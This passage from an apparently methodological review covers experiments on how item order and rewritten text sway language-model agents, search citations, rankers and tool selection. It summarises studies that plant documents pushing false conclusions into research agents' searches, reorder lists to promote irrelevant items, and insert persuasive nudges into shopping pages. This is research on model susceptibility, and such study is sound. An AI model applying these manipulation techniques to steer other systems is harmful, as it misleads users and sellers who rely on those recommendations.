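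No page changed rank in this comparison either. The first result may have benefited less because it already cited good sources, rather than because of its rank. Telling these explanations apart would require moving the same page between ranks and rewriting only that page.

A more recent study, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), did move the same documents, and found that rank hardly mattered. It tested research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The researchers inserted up to three documents supporting a false conclusion into the search results for 100 tasks, and checked whether the final report endorsed it. Averaged over two agent systems with three models each, the reports endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they were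 at the back. Placement changed the rate by no more than 6 points in any of the six combinations of system and model.

These rates directly measure the documents' effect, because no report reached the false conclusion without them. The average of about 65% also left room for rank to raise or lower the rate, although on individual tasks the false conclusion may have been almost certain or almost impossible. The experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect of rank than against a small one. With 100 tasks, each combination's rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so a difference of a few points would be hard to detect.

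The results most likely differ from those for shopping because the agent didn't have to choose only one document. An agent buying one lamp has to reject the other seven, but an agent writing a report can use every document it has read. Position may matter much less when accepting one item doesn't mean rejecting another.

When the documents arrived mattered far more. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived in the first search, 44.2% when they arrived during later research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report, at the very end of the final list of results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that late documents had more influence because the agent did less research afterwards that could challenge them. Some of the rise may also reflect exposure, since the researchers automatically added the documents that arrived just before writing,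 whereas those introduced during later research had to match a search. An experiment that varied only rank within one list would have found almost no order effect.

### Why identical items are not a sufficient test

Testing a model with two identical items can fail to reveal order effects. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found a case in which the model preferred neither position in this test, but order still affected the main experiment.

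Researchers asked models to judge pairs of answers and allowed them to declare a tie. When the two answers were identical and plain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400. The researchers also tested pairs with the same substance, where only one answer had citation-like formatting such as source titles and reference markers. On one set of questions, Claude chose the formatted answer in 50.9% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 47.2%, and nearly all the rest were ties. With these pairs, how often the formatted answer won depended on the order of the two answers for both models.

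GPT-5.5 chose the formatted answer 85.8% of the time, and this rate differed by only 2.7 points between the orders. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it with identical answers, because they ran that test only on the models with the largest order effects.

They conclude that position bias emerged only when the formatting was present, which would be an interaction between position and formatting. But a constant position bias could produce the same results, because a tie option can hide it. Suppose a judge declares a winner only when one answer scores more than 1 point higher than the other, and that coming first adds 0.3 points and the formatting adds 0.9. If the two answers are identical, the first leads by only 0.3, so the judge declares a tie. If one answer has the formatting, it leads by 1.2 and wins when it comes first, but leads by only 0.6 and ties when it comes second. Order therefore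 changes the verdict only when the formatting is present, even though coming first adds 0.3 points in every case.

The number of ties also depends on the instructions. In another test, both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out part of the supporting evidence. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the more complete answer every time. With the strictest prompt, which required a tie if both final answers were correct, it declared a tie 98% of the time and chose the more complete answer the other 2%. A run of ties is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no preference.

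Making the model choose would expose a bias that ties conceal, but identical items would still be an unreliable test. A judge can base its response on the fact that two texts match, without weighing their content as it would with different texts. *Fragile Preferences* also suggests that the bias may run in opposite directions for two copies of a poor description and two copies of a good one. And a strong bias between identical items may have little effect when one text is persuasive enough to determine the choice, as the stronger manipulation was for supplements.

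A test with identical items can therefore reveal an order effect, but it can't rule one out in an experiment with different items. To check for one there, the researcher has to test the old and new descriptions in each position against the same rivals, and report the gain at each position as well as the average.

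## When better text earns a better position

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly chose where each item appeared. In a deployed system, a search or ranking program sets the order, usually using the same text that the seller has rewritten. A lamp's new description might match more searches and move it from fifth place to first, and the model might then buy it more often because it comes first. The new wording caused those extra sales by changing the lamp's position, so a measurement that removes position effects understates what the seller gained.

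### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a text is its effect with position held fixed. The total effect also includes any change in position that the text causes, including whether the search returns the item at all.

Suppose a search system can list a lamp first, list it fifth or leave it out. With the old description, the model buys the lamp in 30% of runs when it is first, 10% when it is fifth and never when it is missing. Two equally persuasive rewrites, A and B, each raise the share to 36% in first place and 13% in fifth. But A uses the words that shoppers search for, while B replaces them with livelier ones, so the lamp's position depends on which rewrite is used.

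| | Runs in first place | Runs in fifth place | Runs left out | Choice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text | 20% | 60% | 20% | 12.0% |
| Rewrite A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 23.2% |
| Rewrite B | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10.1% |

The total effect is a gain of 11.2 points for rewrite A and a loss of 1.9 points for rewrite B. If the placements had stayed as they were with the old text, either rewrite would have raised the share to 15.0%, so each has a direct effect of 3.0 points. Rewrite B reduces the seller's sales even though it makes the model more likely to buy the lamp in any position.

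The formula that separated a text's effect from confounding also applies here, but the text now causes the uneven placement, so the gain from placement counts toward the total effect. The formula averages the text's effect over the new placements, which gives direct effects of 4.2 points for A and 2.1 for B. Averaging over the old placements is also legitimate, so a researcher who reports a direct effect needs to state which placements it covers.

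AI search engines add an earlier step, because they don't search the web for every question. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The first factor can be small. Schulte and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found that ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of repetitions. An experiment that gives the model a fixed set of pages measures only the last factor.

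Publishing the pages on the live web doesn't change this if the researchers then supply the addresses, as Kong and colleagues did in LIVE-GEO. They also tried giving ChatGPT and Grok only the address of a brand's main page, which listed the six products in a new random order on every request. With prices varying by up to 0.2%, CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT was 46.3% with only the main page, compared with 76.3% when ChatGPT received all six addresses. On Grok, the main page gave a slightly higher share, 71.3% compared with 67.5%. The route to the pages can therefore change the results a great deal, and neither route tests whether the engine would find them in an ordinary search.

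### Rewrites that lose the search

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search engine over 171,003 web pages to see how rewriting a page affects each stage. For each of 2,700 queries, a keyword search found candidate pages, a model reordered them, and GPT-5-mini wrote an answer from the top ten and cited its sources. The researchers chose one of those ten pages at random, had a language model rewrite it without seeing the query, put it back in the collection and ran the query again.

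Rewriting the body text made pages harder to find. Averaged over ten methods, the share of target pages in the keyword search's top 20 fell from 58% to 53%. The share that reached the answering model fell from 100% to 84%, and the share it cited fell from 50% to 47%. Some methods replaced common words with technical or unusual ones, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating", so the page no longer matched what people typed. AutoGEO, a method based on rules learned from what AI engines prefer, did worst. Only 58% of its pages still reached the model, and the model cited 39%.

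Every target began in the top ten, so the 100% figure could only fall, even if the rewrites had moved pages up as often as down. The keyword search figure is better evidence of harm because it started at 58% and could have risen.

Rewriting looks more effective when we count only the pages that reached the model. The model cited 50% of the original pages it read, about 56% of the rewritten ones and 67% of AutoGEO's. These differences may not be a direct effect of rewriting, because the pages that remained in the search results were probably the most relevant ones, and the model might have cited them just as often with their original text. Measuring the direct effect would require giving the model the old and new versions of every page at the same position, including the pages that the search dropped.

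The loss also depended on the search system. When Kim and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one that compares meanings, the average share in the top 20 fell only from 68% to 66%, and AutoGEO's relative loss shrank from 36% to 2%. Rewriting only the titles, summaries, headings and machine-readable labels raised the average share in the keyword search's top 20 from 58% to 71% and the citation rate from 50% to 52%. Shopping was the only subject where every rewriting method lowered the citation rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages already suit shoppers and that editing moves them away from the casual tone of shopping queries.

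### Should researchers always randomise position?

The argument for always randomising position has four premises:

1. Position changes how often a model picks an item, even when the text stays the same.
2. If the old and new texts appear in different positions, the difference in choice share mixes the influence of the text with that of position.
3. A change in position is not part of what the text does.
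4. Randomising gives both versions the same positions on average.

If all four premises hold, researchers should always randomise position. The evidence in the earlier sections supports the premises about mixing and balance, and position sways many models. Whether a change in position counts as part of the text's effect depends on the research question.

When a researcher wants to know whether a wording persuades the model, the search system's response to that wording is irrelevant, so position is a nuisance variable. In the lamp example, a test that put each version first and fifth equally often would find a gain of 4.5 points for both rewrites, correctly showing that they are equally persuasive. If the search system chose the positions, the researcher would measure a gain of 11.2 points for A and a loss of 1.9 for B, and might wrongly conclude that B's wording made the text less persuasive.

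When the question is whether this seller gains in the deployed system, the text's influence on its own position is part of the answer. Randomising position would remove that influence, and the seller would publish rewrite B and lose sales. The researcher should instead randomise which version of the text is live and let the system place it. This still balances influences on position that the text doesn't cause, such as a rival's advertising. Where a search engine stores only one version of a page at a time, Martinez recommends randomising across pages or periods.

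Direct effects are also worth measuring because they describe the model, whereas a total effect applies to one ranking system and may change when its operator changes the rules. A researcher who knows a text's effect at each position can combine those effects with a new system's placement rates, as in the table above, to estimate the total effect under that system. Those rates have to come from running the new system with both versions of the text, and an average over random positions can't replace the separate effects at each position.

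### Rank and retrieval in ChatGPT's citations

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied how much a better position is worth in real AI search engines and how far a page's text can earn it. They collected 158,099 answers over 90 days, mostly to questions about home internet in the United States, with a smaller set about business software. To see what happened between question and answer, they sent the 651 internet questions to the same models again through their APIs. For ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5.4 nano, this replay returned the search queries and a ranked list of the pages found.

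Every page that ChatGPT cited was one that its own search had returned. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, usually from near the top of the list:

| Place in ChatGPT's search results | Share of pages cited |
|---|---|
| 1st | 43.8% |
| 6th–10th | 12.2% |
| 11th–20th | 3.5% |

This drop doesn't measure what a seller would gain by moving up, because the page in first place may also answer the question best. The model's familiarity with a website is another possible cause. Chen and Koudas asked the model, with search switched off, which websites it would recommend. Those websites tended to rank higher in its search results, and at equal rank their odds of being cited were 1.6 times those of other websites.

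To separate position from these other causes, Chen and Koudas took eight real sources for each of 100 questions and showed them to two models in eight orders, so that each source appeared once in every position. They repeated this with different labels on the sources, collecting 9,600 answers in total. If position explained the whole drop in the replay, the search engine's original ranking would no longer predict citations after the reordering. If position had no influence, each source would be cited equally often in every position.

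ChatGPT's model fell between those extremes. It cited the same source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last, a gap of 17.6 points (95% interval 15.1 to 20.3). The original ranking also predicted citations, so the drop in the replay reflects both position and differences between the pages. Gemini's model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, cited sources at almost the same rate in every position, with a gap of −0.4 points (−2.3 to 1.6).

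A rough calculation suggests that position accounts for 40% or 56% of ChatGPT's drop, depending on the scale. In the replay, citations fell by about 1.7 in log-odds between first place and places six to ten. In the rotated lists, they fell by about 0.7 from first to eighth, which is 40% of that drop. In percentage points, position would account for 17.6 of 31.6, or 56%. The shares differ because the model cited sources far more often in the rotated lists. It also read excerpts from eight sources there, instead of consulting about 26 pages. A page that moved from eighth place to first would probably gain much less than the replay's citation rates suggest. With Gemini's model, it would gain nothing from the move, although the search would still have to include it among the sources.

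Chen and Koudas also tested how well retrieval explains which pages ChatGPT cites over time. They counted how often the replay returned each page and how often it put the page in the top five. Among pages of the same website, these counts explained 32% of the variation in citations during the 90 days. The pages' own properties, such as length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8%. When they shuffled the retrieval counts among pages of the same website, the shuffled counts explained 0.05%. In the software market, retrieval explained 30% and page properties 10%, but with only 629 pages the difference was not statistically significant.

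The 32% includes the effect of whatever caused the search to return a page, which may include the page's wording, so it is not a position effect. Among pages of the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph was closer to the questions received more citations, about 15.5% more for each standard deviation. Pages with frequently-asked-question blocks, which publishers are often advised to add, received 18.1% more citations when compared across websites but 3.4% fewer when compared within them, and the within-website difference was not significant. These comparisons are between existing pages, so they don't show what would happen if a publisher rewrote one.

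Wording may also be an unreliable way to earn a place in ChatGPT's results. The model writes new search queries each time, and the queries from two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their content. The results' order followed similarity in meaning more closely than shared keywords, but neither explained much of the order. The heavy losses in the keyword version of *SAGEO Arena* may therefore overstate how much a rewritten page would lose on ChatGPT.

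The replay used small models through a programming interface, which may behave differently from the consumer product. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ChatGPT's website retrieved and cited, running 80 questions 20 times each with two fast versions of the model. Rank predicted citation there too, but modestly. Given one cited and one uncited page from the same run, choosing the higher-ranked page would identify the cited one 56% of the time with GPT-5.3 and 62% with GPT-5.5, compared with 50% by guessing. Pages ranked below 15th were still cited 24.0% and 19.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% in the replay. This difference may be partly due to counting, because the study also counts supporting pages attached to a cited source, even if the user never sees a separate link to them.

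More than 40% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for a question appeared in only one of its 20 runs, so estimating a total effect requires repeating the searches as well as the answers.

### Rewriting compared with moving up

Chen and Koudas moved sources without changing their text. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) compared the gain from moving a document with the gain from rewriting it. They gave GPT-4o mini between five and ten documents for each of about 1,900 queries and recorded the order in which it cited them. In some runs they rewrote one document, and in others they moved a randomly chosen document to a particular place in the input. The table shows how many places earlier, on average, the model cited the document after each change. The rewriting figures are for the most successful method in each subject.

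| | Best rewrite | Moved to 1st | Moved to 2nd | Moved to 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 0.36 | 2.77 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 | 1.28 | 0.57 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| Web questions | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.19 | −0.22 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Debates | 0.32 | 1.54 | 0.41 | −0.37 |

Rewriting produced a statistically significant gain in only three of 54 tests, all for retail products or video games. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, every rewriting method made retail products appear later in the citations, but moving a product to first place improved its citation rank by 1.61 places.

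Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimisation, which aims to raise a page in the search results, works much better than rewriting the page for the model. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. They moved the documents by hand, so they measured how much first place helps but not whether a seller could reach it. They also rewrote documents after the search stage, so a rewrite could not earn a better position. A fair comparison would need to measure how far each strategy moves a page in the search results and how much that move helps.

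How much a page gains from moving up depends heavily on where it starts. For retail products, moving from tenth place to fourth improved the citation rank by 0.84 places, while moving from third to first improved it by 2.10. A page that a rewrite lifts by two places might therefore gain much more from its new position than from its persuasiveness if it started near the top, but very little from the new position if it started near the bottom.

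Only one page can come first, so a seller that gains a better position takes it from another. The benefit of persuasive wording also shrank as more sellers used it. In the two product categories where rewriting worked best, the average gain fell towards zero as Puerto and colleagues rewrote more of the ten competing listings. The total effect measured for one seller acting alone therefore poorly predicts the effect when its rivals copy the method.

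### Influence through order alone

Whoever arranges a list can sway a model without changing the list's wording. On a shopping site this is usually the platform, which can sort products by relevance, price or what sellers pay. Jin and colleagues warn that models which largely follow the search order may leave small businesses at the bottom of the results with almost no chance of being recommended. A test of wording alone would miss this influence, because the order is not part of any seller's text.

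*Ranked by Position* treats order as a security problem. The researchers trained language models to rank 25 films, books or fashion items for a user, and measured how often reordering the items could promote one labeled irrelevant in the data. Their main measure, promo@5, is the share of these irrelevant items that rank below fifth on average but enter the top five under at least one of 50 random orders.

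The share was 12.0% for Llama-3.2-3B ranking films. Across Qwen3 models of different sizes, it was 10–14% for films, 23–39% for fashion and 43–57% for books. Larger models were not consistently harder to sway. The researchers suspect that position matters more for the Amazon books and fashion items because the data on them gives the model less information. This fits other studies, which found stronger position effects between similar options.

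Because promo@5 counts the best of 50 orders, it measures what someone could achieve by choosing the order and is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary shuffle. With a single random order, the figure for films was only 2.3%. The models were also specialised rankers that score every item, so the percentages may not apply to an assistant that reads a page and buys something.

Moving an irrelevant film to a favourable position raised its rank by 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.33. The two gains were nearly independent. But adding a genre is only one simple edit, and text optimised for the model might well have a larger effect than position.

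The same experiments suggest a way to check a ranker without searching for a harmful order. An auditor can shuffle the items repeatedly and use Kendall's τ to measure how well the resulting rankings agree. Across 24 combinations of model and product type, promo@5 tended to be higher where agreement was lower (correlation −0.97, or −0.78 after adjusting for differences between product types).

Telling the model to ignore the order didn't help. Promo@5 for films stayed between 12.0% and 13.0% across five wordings of that instruction. Penalising the model during training for changing its ranking when the order changed lowered promo@5 to 0.7%, but ranking quality fell from 0.829 to 0.777 (1 is perfect). A model designed to be unaffected by order had a promo@5 of zero and a ranking quality of 0.784.

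How much a seller can gain from rewording a listing depends on how the platform sorts listings. If it sorts only by payment, a rewrite can't directly earn a better position, so its total effect is its direct effect at the position the seller paid for. If it sorts by how well listings match a search, the same rewrite may move the listing up or down.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a market in which six sellers learn how much to tune their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence. When the platform ranked products by quality, the sellers' tuning raised consumers' gains, measured as quality minus price, by 9.6%. Better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so the tuned descriptions tended to belong to better products. When the platform also learned to rank for its own profit, consumers' gains fell by 37.1%.

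The sellers' tuning helped consumers whenever bids made up 67% of the ranking or less, and did great harm when bids made up all of it. The paper concludes that the ranking rule works like a switch, but the simulation tested no weights between 67% and 100%, so the change could be gradual within that range. The size of the harm also depends on the strong position bias that the simulation assumes. When the simulation removed that bias and kept only the influence of the descriptions, consumers gained 10.3%.

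## Randomising and balancing the order

Position cannot distort a comparison between two versions of a text if both versions appear in each position equally often. Several designs achieve this, but they differ in how many positions they cover and how many runs they need. A design that covers only one or two positions gives a fair comparison in those positions but does not show the text's effect in others.

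The table shows how many different orders each design needs. A researcher has to run each order once with the old text and once with the new, so the smallest complete test takes twice as many runs as there are orders.

| Design | 4 items | 5 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rotations | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Squares that balance neighbours | 4 | 10 | 8 |
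| All permutations | 24 | 120 | 40,320 |

### Fixed, random and reversed orders

The design that needs the fewest runs keeps the list in one order and changes only the treated lamp's text. The lamp never moves, so position cannot confound the comparison, but the result applies only to that position and that set of neighbours. The CORE experiment had this weakness because the product it promoted was always last in the list.

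Using a fresh random order for every run covers many arrangements and takes no planning. Both versions of the text then appear in roughly the same mix of positions. With eight lamps and 200 runs per version, the treated lamp comes first about 25 times, though any count from 16 to 34 would be unremarkable. In the ACES grid with GPT-4.1, the top-left corner would get 37% of choices if all products were identical, and the other seven positions would get between 4% and 13%, or about 9% on average. If the new text came first in 30 of its runs and the old text in 20, the extra ten runs in that corner would add about 1.4 points to the apparent effect of the text. This error shrinks as the number of runs grows, and the ordinary standard error already accounts for it.

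With two lamps, swapping them covers every order. In a longer list, reversing the order tests each item in at most two positions. The first of eight lamps moves to last place, but the fourth only moves to fifth, so it is tested only in the middle of the list.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* works out which position preferences cancel when a researcher presents the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option. With four options, this completely cancels a preference that declines steadily from first to last, but leaves a preference for the outer positions over the inner ones at full strength. It turns a preference for the first position alone into a weaker preference for both ends. The researchers added artificial preferences of these shapes to real models' scores, and the results matched these predictions. The more usual method,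 averaging choice shares over the two orders, only approximately cancels even the steady decline.

### Rotations and Latin squares

To rotate a list, the researcher moves the first item to the end and repeats until the original order returns. Four items give the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put every item in every position once. *BayesBench* (2026) rotates the options in multiple-choice questions and proves that averaging over the rotations removes position bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. If each position instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in the two-item model, rotation still prevents confounding, but a strong position effect can reduce the measured effect of the text.

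Rotations also keep the same items next to each other. A comes directly before B in three of the four orders, and B never comes directly before A. Suppose A's new description adds 5 points to its share in every order, and another 8 points when B comes directly after it, because B looks plain by comparison. The average gain over the four rotations would be 11 points. A comes directly before B in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the average gain over all of them would be 7 points.

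A Latin square is any set of orders in which each item appears once in each position. Rotations form one Latin square, and ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form another. In the second, each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbours occurs exactly once. A comes directly before B in one order out of four, so the measured gain in the example is 7 points, the same as over all 24 orders. This square needs no more runs than the rotations.

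Williams published designs of this kind in 1949. For eight items, the first order can be 1, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5, and each later order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 8 becoming 1. An odd number of items needs a second square containing the reversed orders, so five items take ten orders. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study in which twelve people tried three versions of a data-analysis tool, used all six possible orders for this reason.

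Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, asked sixteen models to interpret fifteen psychotherapy cases, choosing from a list of ten therapeutic frameworks. The task had no correct answer. They used a Williams square to select ten of the list's more than 3.6 million possible orders and ran each order three times, for 30 runs per case and model.

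Balancing the order doesn't reduce a model's position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses to 2,182 dilemmas, with each response reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. Position and choice were only weakly associated, which the paper attributes to its Latin square. But while the square can stop position from favouring one culture, it cannot change how strongly a model prefers the first position, so either the models had only weak position preferences or opposite preferences cancelled out when the paper pooled the models' choices.

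### How many orders are enough

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* also compares rotations with all 24 orders of four options. On average, models changed their answer to 37.7% of questions over the four rotations and to 47.2% over all 24 orders. The researchers read each answer from the model's probabilities instead of sampling it, so these changes are not random variation between runs. Other balanced sets of four orders produced almost the same rate of change as the rotations, but about one in ten of the answers that were stable under rotation changed under a given other set. A lamp that wins in all eight rotations could therefore lose in an order that nobody tested.

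Random orders can work about as well as balanced ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that graded texts on a five-point scale, varying the order in which the prompt listed the scores. It compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders and ten repeats of one order. In 10 of 12 comparisons, grades from the balanced and random orders agreed equally well with human grades, within the margin of error. For models that benefited from varying the order, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

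Those numbers are too low for measuring susceptibility. Agreement with human grades over hundreds of texts can level off after far fewer runs than a researcher needs to detect a two-point change in one lamp's choice share. With few runs per position, a chance imbalance could be as large as the effect.

A researcher can also combine balancing and randomising by shuffling the eight lamps, running all eight rotations of the shuffled list, then shuffling again. The rotations put each lamp in every position equally often, and the shuffles vary which lamps are next to each other. If only one lamp is treated, moving it through the eight positions and shuffling the other seven around it is enough. Running all 40,320 permutations with both texts would take 80,640 runs for a single lamp and gain little.

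No way of ordering the list removes the effect of which rivals are in it. *BiasBusters* (2025) drew subsets from five software tools that do the same job and measured how strongly the models preferred particular tools and particular positions. When the list had two tools, both measures depended heavily on which two they were.

### Why paired orders usually need fewer runs

Paired orders reuse the same set of orders for the old and new texts. Score each run 1 if the model picks the lamp and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the old text's score from the new text's score in the same order. Over *n* orders, the variance of the average difference is

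$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average difference}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2-2\rho\,\sigma_T\sigma_C}{n}$$

where σ*T* and σ*C* are the standard deviations of single scores with the new and old texts, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores for the same order. Independent random orders make ρ zero. Pairing makes it positive if the orders that favour the lamp with its old text also favour it with its new text, and the variance then falls. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) gives the same formula for comparing two models on the same requests, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra data.

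The next table applies the formula to two lamps when the new text has a pull of *t* = 0.5.

| Position effect | Average gain | Correlation ρ | Runs needed, compared with independent orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 12.2 points | 0 | 100% |
| *d* = 1 | 9.8 points | 0.21 | 79% |
| *d* = 3 | 2.3 points | 0.81 | 19% |

The stronger the effect of position, the more trials pairing saves. Exact balance saves nearly as many here if the analysis compares the two texts within each position. In longer lists, pairing also cancels the effect of the rivals' order.

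The saving can also be small. If all eight lamps in the ACES grid were identical, position would explain only about 9% of the variance in whether GPT-4.1 picks a given lamp, so pairing on position alone would save about 9% of the runs. Pairing would save more with a model that nearly always answers the same list in the same way. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that, in tests of models on original and altered images, pairing cut the standard error by about 40% at best and by less than 10% at worst. Pairing can increase the variance if the new text reverses the model's preferred position, because ρ is then negative.

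A researcher also has to choose between testing more orders and repeating the same ones. With *m* random orders and *r* pairs of runs in each, the variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mr}$$

where τ is how much the true gain varies from one order to another, and σ is the random variation in a single pair of runs. Suppose τ is 10 points and σ is 60. Eight orders repeated 25 times give a standard error of 5.5 points, while 200 different orders run once each give 4.3. Repeats don't reduce the first term, and an analysis that treated the 200 repeated pairs as independent would report an error of only about 4.3. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how often the model changes its choice when nothing else changes.

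### Pairing in the ACES seller experiment

The seller experiment in ACES is a good example of pairing. Allouah and colleagues used the same 200 shuffles of the eight products before and after the rewrite, so the treated product had the same position and neighbours in both runs of each pair.

Across the eight product categories, the new description raised the product's choice share by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The standard errors were 1.3 to 1.4 points.

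A few products produced most of the average gain. With GPT-4.1, the eight gains add up to about 45 points, of which the mousepad contributed 21.8 and the office lamp 16.3. With Claude, toilet paper gained 15.4 points and a phone cover 9.0. Together these exceed the total for all eight categories, so the other six products lost a little on balance. The mousepad's rewrite mostly rearranged facts already in its title, moving "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward and adding "large". The same rewrite gained 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini.

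The change was not significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and model, but those rewrites may still have had an effect. For a product with a choice share near 20%, two independent sets of 200 runs give a standard error of about 4 points on the difference, so a real gain of 5 points would often go undetected. The reported errors for the averages are also about what independent orders would give, so either the analysis did not use the pairing of orders or the pairing saved few runs.

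Shared shuffles don't protect against changes in the model over time. All the runs with the old text came before those with the new text, because the seller's model needed the original sales figures to write its description. Once that description existed, the researchers could have run the old text again, alternating it with the new one.

### Editing live pages with ABxLab

ACES is a purpose-built shop, whereas *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* introduces ABxLab, which works with existing websites. Each time an AI agent loads a page, ABxLab fetches it, edits the HTML and passes the edited version to the agent. The edit can change a price or rating, or insert a sentence under the product title, such as "This product is a best seller!"

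The researchers opened two product pages in separate tabs and told the agent to put the better product in the basket. They drew 50 pairs of products from the same categories, put each pair in random order, and tested ten sentences, which they call nudges. Each nudge appeared on neither product, on the first or on the second, which makes 1,500 combinations for each of 17 models. They then repeated the experiment with new pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the pages so that the prices were equal too.

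Here are the changes in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

| | Viewed first: original pairs | Viewed first: equal rating and price | Nudged: original pairs | Nudged: equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −5.1 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 responded four times as strongly to the nudges when the products' ratings and prices matched. Susceptibility measured on clearly different products can therefore be far too low for products that are nearly alike. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it viewed first almost regardless of anything else, which probably masked the effect of the nudges, measured at about zero.

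The design puts the nudge in each position equally often but doesn't test each pair in both orders. With 50 pairs in random order, the average effect of a nudge should be sound. The result for any single pair, though, may depend on which product came first.

"First" is also ambiguous in this experiment. The agent started on the right-hand tab, so the product it viewed first was second in the row of tabs. In the matched experiments, most models favoured the product they viewed second, which could equally be a preference for the left-hand tab. Starting the agent on the left-hand tab in half the runs would separate the effect of viewing order from that of tab position.

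### Testing one field of a tool description

A researcher can also give the new text to every item in turn. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) did this with software tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. The tools in each test could all do the task, and they differed only in one field, such as the description, and a random two-letter suffix on the name.

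The researchers gave each tool each version of the field equally often, and rotated the tools so that each appeared in every position equally often. With 50 user requests, this took 100 runs per field for two tools, 300 for three and 1,000 for five. The count rises quickly because they tested every way of assigning the two versions to the tools.

Even this design could not measure every effect. When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92–100% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the first tool, both when the names differed and when the descriptions differed. Claude therefore picked each version in half the runs, and it is impossible to tell from those choices whether it had a weak preference or none.

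Stronger differences outweighed position. When one tool took its inputs as separate fields and the other bundled them into one, GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with separate fields in 97% of runs and the first-listed tool in only 51%. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore check how often the model chose by position, and add options or use a stronger text before concluding that the wording doesn't matter.

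### Labels, reloads, unopened pages and late offers

A script that shuffles the lamps may leave each lamp with its original number. If the treated lamp is "Product 1" wherever it appears, a model biased towards the label "1" will favour it in every run. The comparison between the old and new texts is still fair if both use the same label, but the lamp's starting share is inflated, as it would be if the lamp always appeared in a good position. If the label changes along with the text, the effects of the two can't be separated. Shuffling the labels separately from the items solves both problems.

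Attaching the labels to the positions instead, so that the first lamp is always "A", balances both together but can't show whether the model prefers the label or the position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that a model that always follows one letter then looks as if it has no preference. Reporting the choice shares for each label and position, as well as for each item, makes it possible to distinguish such a model from one that has no preference.

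A shopping site may also reshuffle its results when a page reloads. An agent that opens a listing and goes back can then see a different order from the one the researcher recorded. The researcher should fix the order for the whole session and log what the agent receives on each page load. A tool like ABxLab could fix the order on someone else's site, because it can make the same edit each time the page loads.

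Agents often open only some of the listings. ABxLab instructed its agents to visit every tab, which suits a test of how they compare products but removes any effect of position on what they open. If agents may skip pages, it is safer to keep every run and report separately how often they opened the treated lamp's page. Discarding the runs in which they never opened it can bias the result when the edit changes the title or preview, because the remaining runs with the new text may differ in other ways from those with the old text.

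When offers arrive one at a time, as in *Magentic Marketplace*, the researcher also has to balance their arrival times. A persuasive offer may be longer and take its seller's model more time to write, so its wording could make it arrive later. To measure the direct effect of the wording, the researcher can write all the offers in advance and release them on a schedule that gives each version every arrival slot equally often. To measure the total effect, the researcher should keep any delay the wording causes.

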